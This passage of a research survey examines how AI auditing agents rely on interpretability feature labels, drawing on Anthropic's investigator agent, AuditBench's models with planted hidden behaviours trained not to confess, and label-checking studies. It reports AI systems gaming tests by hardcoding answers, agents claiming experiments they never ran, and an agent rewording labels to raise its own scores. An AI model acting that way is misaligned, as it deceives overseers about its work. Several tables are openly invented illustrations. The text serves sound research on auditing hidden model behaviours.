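Many labels are good enough for much of what an agent does with them. Tian and colleagues studied a million-feature SAE in which 2,061 features passed their filters. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on the automated interpretability test, and 94% of those 1,347 were active on more than half of the new passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that input and output descriptions were similar for 41 of 100 features, so a label written from a feature's inputs often describes its output fairly well too.

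Even an unreliable label can save the agent a lot of work. In the earlier invented example, more than half of the 25 search results were useless, but a feature from that list was still 1,200 times as likely to be relevant as one picked at random from the database. Reading ten passages of 32 tokens for each of the 25 features takes about 8,000 tokens, so the agent can check all of them and discard the useless ones.

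The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested treated the label "AI governance and oversight" as a reason to ask the target about regulation, not as evidence of the target's opinions.

The standard rises when the label itself becomes part of the evidence:

| What the agent does with the label | What has to be true | Fault that does most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which feature to examine next | The label is better than a random guess | Too vague, or on a different subject |
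| Reports that the target is representing a topic | Most activations of this strength fit the label | Too narrow, or one of several meanings |
| Reports that a topic is absent | The feature is active on nearly all texts about the topic | Too broad |
| Predicts what the feature does to the output | The label describes effects as well as inputs | Written only from inputs |
| Reports that the target performed an act | The feature separates the act from talk about it | Names a topic |

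## What agents do with a plausible label

A wrong label does lasting harm if the agent stops looking for other explanations or interprets the target's answers to fit the label. Most of the evidence comes from two projects, Anthropic's investigator agent and AuditBench. Both measured whether agents found a planted behaviour, so they provide only indirect evidence of how agents weigh labels.

### Anthropic's investigator agent

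In July 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent on the model from its earlier auditing game, a model that exploits supposed errors in reward models. To win, the agent had to identify the model's hidden goal. It could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools.

In the bottled-water case, the agent got its hypothesis from interpretability tools but tested it before accepting it. If the target had given ordinary advice, the agent would have wasted a few messages and could have tried another idea. A test like this would also protect the agent against a misleading feature label.

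The test supports a claim about what the target does, but it is weaker evidence about any feature that prompted the test, because the target could give the same answers for unrelated reasons. The test also doesn't identify the hidden goal, because recommending bottled water is one habit and the agent had to work out what many such habits had in common.

The agent solved the game in 13% of single runs under conditions that Anthropic considered realistic. Anthropic found that the agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. These can come from conversations or training documents as well as features, so the low success rate doesn't measure trust in labels.

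The agent also had trouble keeping track of its own work over a long investigation, in ways a human auditor would not. This could make a doubtful label more influential, because an agent that notes "deception feature active" and later forgets which texts it checked has only the label to rely on.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning the game. But it developed and tested the agent on the same game, and warns that the results may therefore be unrepresentative.

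### Pooling parallel runs

Anthropic raised the success rate to 42% by running many copies of the agent in parallel and having an outer agent combine their findings. If each run succeeds independently with a probability of 13%, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^k$$

This comes to 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. The formula assumes that the outer agent always recognises a correct answer among the wrong ones. It also ignores cases where no single run has the whole answer but the outer agent solves the game by combining partial findings.

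Pooling helps with fixation because chance partly determines which idea a run gets stuck on. One run might settle on bottled water and another on chocolate in recipes. An outer agent that reads both reports can ask what the two habits have in common, which is the right question in this game.

Every run that retrieves a mislabeled feature reads the same wrong label from the database. Suppose one label in five is wrong and agents always believe what they read. Ten runs that retrieve the same feature then have a one in five chance of all being wrong about it. If each run instead made independent mistakes at the same rate, all ten would be wrong only about once in ten million cases. An outer agent that treats agreement between runs as confirmation will therefore be too confident in anything the runs took from a label.

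Pooling also can't recover a relevant feature if every run skips it because of its label. One remedy is to vary what the runs read, for example by giving some runs labels from a different labelling model and others example texts without labels. If the groups disagree about what a feature means, the outer agent has a reason to check that feature.

### The AuditBench targets

AuditBench compared 13 sets of tools on the same 56 target models. Sheshadri and colleagues made the models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which they trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The 14 planted behaviours range from flattering every user to giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

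The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. Some targets learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained the targets not to confess, using either supervised training on conversations from which a language model had removed the confessions, or KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. These combinations produced 56 targets.

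The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. It was told that there was a planted behaviour, and was asked to keep several hypotheses active and compare each suspected trigger with close alternatives. It had to support each candidate behaviour with exact quotations from the target, so a feature label alone was not enough. Agents with looser instructions might rely on labels more.

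The scoring, however, does not penalise an agent for believing wrong labels. An agent with nine false predictions and one correct one gets full credit. The success rates show how often agents missed the behaviour, but not how often they reached false conclusions.

### Labels that the agent never saw

AuditBench's SAE tool uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter the features from its 50 fixed prompts by label, so the audit relies on the labels before the agent reads anything.

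The first filter has instructions to exclude a feature when in doubt. It removes features for punctuation, linking words and general assistant behaviour, and features without a meaningful label. It keeps specific topics, goals and anything "concerning, surprising, or unexpected". The second filter scores how well the features at each token fit a common theme, from 0 to 1, and the tool drops tokens that score below 0.4. The researchers chose this threshold using 12 of the targets because lower values let in too much noise and higher ones removed too many tokens.

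These rules could remove features that matter. The first filter would probably have discarded the feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", which produced confessions in the Secret Agenda experiments. The second filter's instructions exclude features about the assistant's communication style, but some planted behaviours, such as flattery and growing enthusiasm, are stylistic.

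Agents are more likely to accept features with alarming labels. Many of the fixed prompts ask about secrets, for instance "What are you not allowed to say?", and would probably activate features about concealment in almost any model. The tool shows only the target's features, not those of an ordinary Llama model on the same prompts, so an agent could easily mistake the subject of the prompts for a sign of what the target is hiding.

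### AuditBench's results

The paper now reports a 35.5% success rate for the default agent, which can only talk to the target. Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% in their March 2026 blog post. For the paper, the researchers repeated the experiments after correcting a fault in the KTO training data and retraining the affected targets.

| Tool in addition to conversation | Success rate over all targets |
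|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of the same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's answer. The scaffolded versions have another model write 20 or 100 varied inputs from the agent's hint, then run them all and return the results.

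SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target. They were one of five tools that use the target's internals, along with two kinds of steering, activation oracles and the logit lens, which reads the target's predictions before its final layer. On targets that had learned from documents and been trained with supervision not to confess, the average success rate with these five tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for the default agent. Activation oracles and one of the steering methods did best. On targets with KTO training, the five tools lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

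*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that researchers had not planted and found no benefit. It cautions that results from auditing games can depend heavily on how researchers trained the target model. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also concludes that activation oracles have not clearly helped agents that use interpretability tools.

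Differences in setup may explain why these results appear to conflict with Anthropic's finding that interpretability tools were key to winning its game. Goodfire had made AuditBench's SAE for the ordinary Llama model, so its dictionary may have lacked features for the planted behaviours. Agents also failed at Anthropic's game when their SAE had not been trained on the synthetic documents. In addition, the AuditBench agent couldn't choose which text to search for features. The weak results could come from the dictionary, the prompts, the filters, the labels or the agent.

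### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' output without having an agent investigate, to separate the quality of a tool from the skill of the agent. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the output in a single prompt and guessed ten behaviours. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the planted behaviour and judged whether each piece of output would lead an auditor towards it.

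Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the agent's investigations, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Hindsight may explain part of this gap. A judge that knows the target opposes AI regulation will immediately see why a label about regulatory frameworks is relevant. The agent sees the same label in a long list and, as the researchers point out, doesn't know what to look for.

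The results with scaffolded tools show that a tool's usefulness depends heavily on how the agent uses it. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with the plain version found the behaviour in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained targets whose behaviours the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Label search might benefit from similar help, such as a tool that automatically tries synonyms and descriptions of the situation, but AuditBench did not test this.

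Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. But even a more capable agent can't draw the right conclusion from a feature missing from its list.

### When agents follow a good label

The clearest success with the SAE tool was on a target that argues against AI regulation. The target had learned this behaviour from documents and had supervised training not to confess it. The default agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs, and the agent with SAE features found it in eight.

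If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 1.5% of comparisons. The researchers picked this example from 56 targets, so chance could still explain the gap. That is less likely given their account, in which the agent followed labels about AI governance to the right questions. Other tools did better on the same target. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

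The researchers had also used this target, along with 11 others, to develop their tools and choose the 0.4 threshold, so the SAE tool may have worked better on it than it would on a new target.

Agents were less successful with a target that hardcodes test cases. When this target gets an impossible programming problem, it writes code that returns the expected answers to the tests and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE tool returned directly relevant labels, such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and programming and didn't test whether the target would cheat.

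One label may have left the agent more work than the other. If a target opposes AI regulation, it can reveal its opinion when someone asks about regulation, so the agent can take its question almost directly from the label. A target that hardcodes test cases can still answer ordinary programming questions correctly, so to expose it the agent has to invent an impossible problem, supply the tests and read the code.

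Agents had the same difficulty with evidence that did not come from features. One target's planted behaviour was to become more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds test conversations with a target, described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

### Four kinds of error

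An agent can mishandle a label in at least four ways, and a low success rate doesn't show which of them occurred.

| Error | What the agent does | Evidence for feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Under-using the tool | Makes too few searches or ignores the results | Inferred from text completion and prefilling |
| Missing the hypothesis | Reads an accurate label but doesn't work out what to test | Observed with the target that hardcodes test cases |
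| Chasing a false lead | Spends its effort on a misleading label | Inferred from honesty steering and Petri summaries |
| Anchoring | Keeps to a label despite sufficient evidence against it | Inferred from fixation on early hypotheses |

Agents would under-use feature labels in a different way than text completion. AuditBench's SAE tool returns the same list on every call, so one call is enough, but the agent can still read the list carelessly. In label search, an agent might stop after one query because the results look relevant.

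"Missing the hypothesis" is the only one of the four errors that AuditBench illustrates with feature labels. The paper describes what the agents did with the programming labels, but this example doesn't show how often agents fail to use accurate labels.

**Chasing a false lead** is the behavior best supported by evidence from other tools. Honesty steering adds a direction to the target's activations, meant to make it more truthful. The steered targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents investigated these admissions instead of looking elsewhere. On document-trained targets with supervised training against confessing, the agent scored 11 percentage points below the default when using honesty steering.

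The label "honesty" may itself be misleading. The researchers computed the direction from one pair of replies to a question about whether the model was designed to dismiss serious concerns, one admitting it and the other denying it. "Admitting to a hidden purpose" would describe the difference about as well, and might explain the false confessions.

Petri's summaries are closer to feature labels, because the agent reads short descriptions written by another language model. The researchers ran Petri's 106 standard scenarios on each target and gave the agent summaries of the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Agents that read these summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. In half of these runs, the agent tested hypotheses taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never considered.

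The effect of the summaries depended on the behaviour. When the target deferred to users who were wrong, agents with Petri identified it in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent. When the target withheld information to protect animals, they identified it in only 37, compared with 60. Feature labels could shift an agent's attention similarly, helping when they point to the planted behaviour and hurting when they point elsewhere. But a Petri summary describes something the target did in a conversation, so an agent has better reason to trust it than a feature label.

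Anchoring is harder to identify than a false lead. An agent that tests a wrong label and then drops it has lost time but wasn't anchored. Researchers have to compare agents that see the same evidence but see the label at different points to show anchoring. AuditBench's comparison of tools can't show this, because each tool gives the agent different evidence.

### An experiment with swapped labels

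A direct test of how far agents trust labels would keep the activations fixed and change only the labels. It could work as follows:

1. Choose targets with known behaviours. For each, find a relevant feature and establish what it responds to from texts across its whole range of activations, without using its label.
2. Retrieve features by activation on a fixed text, so that every run gets the same features, activation strengths and example texts.
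3. Give each run one of three versions of the list. One has correct labels, one has a wrong but plausible label on the relevant feature, and one has no labels.
4. Let the agent investigate and write its report.
5. Have a judge that doesn't know which version the agent saw compare the report with the feature's true description and with the wrong label.

The following invented results are for 100 runs of each version:

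| Version | Conclusion fits the true description | Conclusion fits the wrong label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 60 | 3 | 37 |
| No labels | 45 | 3 | 52 |
| Swapped label | 15 | 48 | 37 |

Without labels, three agents reach the wrong conclusion by coincidence. The swapped label raises this to 48, so it accounts for 45 of the 100 conclusions. A correct label increases the number of right conclusions by 15, and a wrong one reduces it by 30. If a share $q$ of the labels in a database is wrong, showing labels changes the success rate by

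$$15(1-q) - 30q = 15 - 45q$$

percentage points. In this example, labels improve the success rate only if fewer than a third of them are wrong. The calculation treats every bad label as equally misleading, but one that is slightly too broad would probably do less damage than a swapped one. It also gives no extra weight to false accusations, which an auditor may consider worse than an inconclusive report.

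The wrong label has to be believable. Few agents would accept "chess openings" for a feature that activates on sales conversations, so an absurd label would make them look more careful than they are. A better wrong label would copy a fault found in real labels, such as naming a topic instead of an act or giving only one of a feature's several meanings.

#### Separating reasonable trust from anchoring

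If 80% of labels are correct and an agent has no other evidence, it should usually believe a label. Suppose it then reads example texts that are ten times as likely if the label is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the label is right fall from 4:1 to 4:10, a probability of about 29%. An agent that still reports the label as fact is trusting it too much.

To test for anchoring, researchers could show half of the agents the swapped label before the example texts and the other half the label after the texts. Both groups end up with the same evidence, so the order should make no difference. If 30 of 50 agents follow the label when it comes first, but only 18 of 50 when it comes last, showing it first raises the share of agents who follow it by 24 percentage points.

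Researchers could also run the experiment with and without giving agents access to the target. Agents that can question the target have a chance to discover that a label is wrong, as in the bottled-water case. If they follow wrong labels as often as agents that can't, questioning the target isn't helping them correct the error.

The same runs could measure all four kinds of error:

| Error | Labels shown | What to count |
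|---|---|---|
| Under-using the tool | Any version | Runs that never open the list or mention one of its features |
| Missing the hypothesis | Correct | Runs that read the relevant label but never make a test that could reveal the behaviour |
| Chasing a false lead | Swapped | Questions to the target about the subject of the wrong label |
| Anchoring | Swapped | Difference in wrong conclusions between label first and label last |

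#### Running the test on AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues have released their targets, agent and evaluation framework, so AuditBench would be a practical place for this experiment. Its SAE tool already uses fixed prompts. Researchers would need to filter the features once, using the original labels, before swapping or removing labels. Otherwise, the new wording could change which features pass the filters, and agents in different groups would see different features. The tool would also have to show example texts so that agents can check the labels against them. The scoring would have to count false conclusions as well as successes.

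Sixteen runs per version would be too few for a precise result. If 8 of 16 agents followed a swapped label, the true rate could plausibly be from 25% to 75%. If 50 of 100 did, the range would be about 40% to 60%. But 100 runs with one feature would measure trust in only one label, which might be unusually convincing. Ten runs with each of ten features would give a better idea of how agents treat labels in general.

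## Checking a label against raw activations

An agent doesn't have to take a label on trust. A full check against the feature's activations has six steps:

1. Hide the label and describe the feature afresh from its example texts.
2. Read texts with weak and middling activations as well as the strongest.
3. Write new texts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and others that should not.
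4. Change one element of a text at a time.
5. Run the feature on the transcripts under audit.
6. Revise the label or reject it.

The agent can often do steps 1 and 2 with only the database, but it has to run the target model with its SAE for steps 3 to 5.

In a hypothetical audit of whether a shop's chatbot misleads its customers, a label search returns a feature labelled "deception".

### Describing the feature without its label

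Finding a feature by searching for "deception" biases an agent toward reading the texts that activate it as being about deception. The agent should therefore have a fresh copy of itself, without the label or the query, describe what the texts have in common. In the shop audit, the copy's description is "accusations that someone has lied", so the agent can test whether the feature responds to deception or to accusations of it.

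The *SAGE* system (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four competing descriptions of a feature instead of one. GPT-5 writes them from the ten texts that activate the feature most, and at least one must describe what should not activate it.

Some researchers already treat database labels with this kind of caution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, based its own labels on example texts and used Neuronpedia's only as a cross-check. *SAEVerbalizer* needed Neuronpedia labels as training data but found that their reliability varied substantially, so it used a language model to filter out labels that were too vague or that the example texts did not consistently support.

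Generating a new description costs almost nothing. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) found that describing a feature with GPT-4o mini took one model call and 727 tokens, and cost $0.0002. But a new description that agrees with the old label is only weak support for it, as with the three matching labels for feature 12748.

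### Reading weak and middling activations

A feature's strongest activations are a tiny share of the total and unusually consistent. Parkhamchuk and Payne studied automatic labels in the autumn 2025 round of the mentoring programme SPAR. They found that the top examples often suggested a clear pattern, but over 98% of activations were weaker and looked much noisier.

The agent can divide the activations into five bands by strength and read ten passages from each. At 32 tokens per passage, this comes to 1,600 tokens. To estimate label precision, it then has to weight each band by the number of activations in it. Suppose the label fits all of the strongest 2% of activations and 40% of the rest. Its precision is

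$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.4 = 0.41$$

An agent that read only the strongest passages would have put it at 100%.

In the shop audit, passages with middling activations are about scams and fake reviews, and those with the weakest include "false teeth" and "fake leather". If the agent decides that its description holds only above a certain activation, it should record that threshold with the label.

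If the database keeps only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, the agent has to run the target model over a text collection to find weaker ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne collected activations over 30 million tokens. A run like this is easier to justify when the agent has many features to check, since it gives activations for the whole dictionary.

### Writing texts to test the description

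Testing a feature on new texts can show that its label is too broad, which the example texts can't show. Han and colleagues give an example from the model Qwen3-4B, where Neuronpedia described a feature as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". In their system's tests, the feature was active on "can't" but stayed at zero on "won't" and "don't".

Texts that should not activate the feature need to be similar to the ones that should. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent suspected that one feature responded to recorded evidence, so it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. In the feature-finding benchmark by Tan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate feature for the concept of a cat. Its activation reached 32.92 on sentences about cats, but also 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". The agent concluded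 that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose a different feature.

*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a tool that puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and measures the feature's activation each time. The tool can find triggers an agent wouldn't think of. But texts this short are a poor test of a feature that depends on context, as a feature for deception probably would.

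The number of texts limits what the agent can conclude. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not. Even if all 24 results match the label, the feature could still be inactive on up to 22% of texts that should activate it and active on up to 22% of texts that should not, at 95% confidence for each rate. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, agents wrote an average of 33 to 115 different texts per investigation and used them to compare 14 to 80 features.

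The test texts an agent writes may also differ from the texts that matter. In the same benchmark, three agents chose features for Portuguese text that were inactive on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain but active on English controls such as a warranty statement. An agent can reduce this risk by including real texts or having a different model write some of the tests.

### Changing one element

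When a good set of texts still doesn't show which of their properties activates the feature, the agent can make pairs of texts that differ in a single element. Kimi K3, another agent in the benchmark, translated a Portuguese sentence about going to the market into Spanish and English. The feature it was testing reached 26.33 on the Portuguese version, 1.80 on the Spanish and 0 on the English. All three had the same subject, so the difference in activation came from the language.

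In the shop audit, the agent gets these invented results:

| Text | What the agent changed | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "She says the seller lied about the kettle" | Starting text | 5.8 |
| "She says the seller forgot about the kettle" | Lying to forgetting | 0 |
| "The seller admits he lied about the kettle" | Accusation to confession | 1.2 |
| "This kettle has no known faults", with faults listed in the instructions | Starting text for a second pair | 0.2 |
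| "This kettle has no known faults", with no faults listed | False to true | 0.2 |

The top three rows support the description "accusations that someone has lied". The other two suggest that the feature doesn't distinguish a false statement from a true one.

Each pair takes only two short runs of the target, but an edit can easily change more than one thing by accident. In *Would this change your answer?*, agents edited prompts to find the cause of a model's behaviour. A language model then checked the edits and flagged about a tenth of them for changing several things at once. Edits to long transcripts were especially likely to do this.

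Agents also misread the results of well-designed tests. Claude Opus 5 compared the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, and chose a feature whose activation reached 3.81 on the Portuguese text and 4.50 on the English. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature about clinical symptoms and settled on one that reached 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms, an activation it called negligible in its report.

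A short program can catch such errors. Before running a test, the agent writes down how the activations should differ if the description is correct, for instance that every text in one group will have a higher activation than every text in the other. The program compares the measured activations with this prediction and returns a pass or a fail, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent reads a table.

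### Running the feature on the transcripts under audit

A description that holds for short test sentences may not hold for the conversations in the audit, so the agent records which tokens in the transcripts activate the feature and how strongly. In the shop audit, most of the activations are in customers' messages rather than the chatbot's replies, which again fits accusations better than deception.

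The agent also needs to know how often the feature is active when nothing is wrong. It can compute the activations by running the target once over each transcript, but transcripts correctly sorted into deceptive and honest ones are harder to get.

Suppose the agent has 100 deceptive transcripts and 100 honest ones. The feature is active in 30 of the deceptive transcripts and 10 of the honest ones, perhaps because customers complain more when the chatbot has misled them. Its sensitivity to deception is therefore 30%. Of the 40 transcripts that activate it, 30 (75%) are deceptive.

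This 75% depends on half of the transcripts being deceptive. If $s$ is the feature's sensitivity, $f$ is the share of honest transcripts that activate it and $b$ is the share of all transcripts that are deceptive, then the share of activating transcripts that are deceptive is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In real use, perhaps only 1% of conversations are deceptive. The feature's behaviour stays the same, but the result is very different:

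| Transcripts | Deceptive and active | Honest and active | Deceptive share of active transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deceptive, 100 honest | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 100 deceptive, 9,900 honest | 30 | 990 | 2.9% |

If an agent reported deception in every transcript where the feature was active, about 97% of its reports would be wrong. An inactive feature would be even less informative, because the chance of deception would fall only from 1% to 0.8%.

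The feature can still help the agent decide which transcripts to read. Of the 1,020 transcripts that activate it, 30 are deceptive, compared with about 10 in a random sample of the same size.

For half of the transcripts where the feature is active to be deceptive, with the same sensitivity, it could be active in only 0.3% of honest ones. By the rule of three, the agent would have to find no activations in about 1,000 honest transcripts to show this, so a dozen control texts are far too few.

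Counting only strong activations may help. If the feature's activation exceeds 4 in 12 of the deceptive transcripts and one of the honest ones, the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive rises to about 11% at a 1% base rate. But the feature's sensitivity falls to 12%, and the 11% estimate depends on a single honest transcript.

### Revising or rejecting the label

After testing a description, Han and colleagues' system can accept it, reject it, refine it, or keep it for now and try a different text. In the shop audit, the agent changes the label to "accusations of lying, mostly by customers" and stops treating the feature as evidence about the chatbot's honesty.

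The agent should test the revised label on new texts, because it wrote the revision to fit the old ones. If the passages that activate the feature at different strengths have nothing in common, the agent can record that the feature has no reliable label, which is more useful than a vague phrase that covers everything. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, InterpAgent, reports several distinct descriptions when they perform about equally well.

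The agent should also save every version of the description with its test results. In several runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne saw their agent reach a correct description, keep refining it and end with a worse one. In long runs, early findings got lost among later ones. Letting the agent save notes and read them before its final answer consistently improved the result.

A saved record of the activations also protects against invented experiments, because an auditor can't tell from a written summary whether an agent ran a check. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a researcher describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies, which remove part of a model to see what changes, when their code showed they hadn't.

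### An agent that checked its labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne began with a manual review of the first 50 features in layer 20 of a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled them with Delphi, the pipeline by Paulo and colleagues. The researchers wrote their own description of each feature and judged Delphi's label by five criteria, including whether it covered most activations, had clear limits and mentioned any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed:

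| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Described inputs when the feature is mainly about the next token | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words where 14 were enough |

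The 38% failure rate is a rough figure. Even if these labels were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The 38% also includes the three labels that were only hard to read. If those don't count as failures, the rate is 32%.

The researchers then built an agent, also based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to avoid these faults. It could read passages from the whole range of activations, see which output tokens a feature promotes, write test texts, steer the target and score its own descriptions. They compared its labels with Delphi's on 27 features. Human interpretability experts also described the same features, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model.

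| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Mean | Features on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent and Delphi each won on 13 of the 27 features, so the results don't show a real difference between them. The agent could see its scores as it worked, which gave it a chance to optimise for them, but its testing still brought no gain.

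Letting the agent see its scores may have done harm. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its description 45 times for a 2% gain without investigating further. It rarely used steering, which could have identified features that mainly affect the output, because steering did not improve its scores. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both the agent and Delphi.

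The agent corrected some labels. Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the agent's labels shorter and easier to read than Delphi's.

### Why a better label can get a lower score

It is odd that the human descriptions scored low, because the experts wrote them to meet the researchers' criteria for a good label. The scoring method may be part of the explanation. EleutherAI, which developed Delphi, treats a label as a classifier that predicts whether a feature is present in a text, so the score depends on both the label's accuracy and how easily the scorer can apply it.

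For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also included "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, but it scored 59%.

A short label can score higher this way even when the longer one is more accurate. Suppose the test has 100 activating texts and 100 others, and "so far" appears in 95 of the activating texts and none of the others. A scorer that looks only for this phrase gets 195 of 200 answers right, or 97.5%. A complete label can add at most five correct answers, and it scores lower than the short one if its extra detail leads the scorer to make more than five mistakes.

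The scores also don't measure a feature's effects on the output. The scorer has to predict activations from texts, and a description of what comes next helps little with that. For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the human label described this effect and scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label described patterns in the input and scored 85.5%.

For a third feature, which the experts described as grammatical words in nonstandard uses, the human label scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative label should score about 50%, so the scorer was probably applying the label in a way its writers did not intend. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate when they tested it by hand.

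The results also suggest that the features themselves limit the scores. The best label scored 91.6% on average when a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's total activation, and 76.7% when no token accounted for as much as a tenth, though each group had only five features. If some features have no short, accurate description, checking their labels won't produce one.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the human labels scored well below the best label in both groups. Either the experts' labels were worse than the researchers believed, or the scorer could not use them properly. A more capable scorer might follow the qualifications in those labels, but Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout.

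### Studies that report better labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that InterpAgent improves on one-shot labels. For each feature, a language model first wrote a label from the strongest examples. The same model then revised the label up to four times, based on results from test texts. The researchers ranked all the versions on seven measures and recorded whether the original or a revision ranked first.

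| Model | Features | Original came first | A revision came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These percentages may overstate the improvement, because up to four revisions compete with one original. If all five versions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%, and Claude's is only slightly better, with the original winning for 10 of 60 features when chance would give 12. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first more often than any single round of revision.

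The 80% is only a rough guide. When the process stopped early, there were fewer revisions, so chance would give them a smaller share. The revisions may also be so similar that they do well or badly together. Comparing each original directly with the final revision would avoid both problems.

The measures are also noisy. InterpAgent's versions for one feature include two almost identical descriptions of informal French in discussions of technology. On one description's test texts, the feature was clearly more active where it should have been, but on the other's it was less active there. Such differences can easily decide which version ranks first.

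For the same feature, checking led to better labels. The original label described knowledge and understanding of technology but didn't mention French. Texts written to fit it activated the feature no more than the controls did. All four revised labels mentioned French, and all four ranked above the original.

Han and colleagues provide better evidence of improvement. They compared *SAGE* with Neuronpedia's labelling method on 120 features from three models, with GPT-5 writing the labels in both cases. To measure generative accuracy, they had a language model write sentences from each label and calculated the share that activated the feature to more than half of its highest level in the ten example texts. Averaged over the 12 layers they tested, this share was 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 with *SAGE*. Predictive accuracy, the correlation between the activations that a model predicts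 from the label and the true ones, rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

Generative accuracy is hard to improve by rewording a label alone, because sentences generated from the label have to activate the feature in the target model. But a label can score well by describing only the strongest of the feature's triggers. *SAGE* also revises its labels using much the same test, so some of its gain may come from optimizing for that test.

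| | Parkhamchuk and Payne | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that checks the label | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
| Features | 27 | 60 to 1,600 per model | 120 |
| Measure | Mean of detection, fuzzing and embedding scores | Rank on seven measures | Generative and predictive accuracy |
| Result of checking | 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for one-shot labels | A revision came first for 64% to 83% of features | 0.59 compared with 0.30, and 0.71 compared with 0.64 |

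The disagreement may be partly due to the choice of model, since GPT-5 may design better tests than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the measures probably matter too. Writing new texts mainly helps find labels that are too broad. Narrowing such a label raises generative accuracy, because sentences written from a broad label often don't activate the feature. Detection scores often don't reflect the improvement, because detection uses random texts for comparison.

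Checking may also help most with difficult features. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* describes agents that form hypotheses and test them on new texts. For hard-to-interpret features, their labels gave 7.7% better prediction accuracy than labels from existing methods. In one case, the agents found that a feature is active on tokens that express conceptual parallelism, a pattern the researchers had not been able to identify themselves.

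### What checking costs

The price of a check depends mostly on the model and on how long the agent keeps going:

| Work | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh description | GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 per feature |
| InterpAgent, four revisions | GPT-4o mini | $0.006 per feature |
| InterpAgent, four revisions | GPT-5.4 | $0.12 per feature, estimated |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 per feature |
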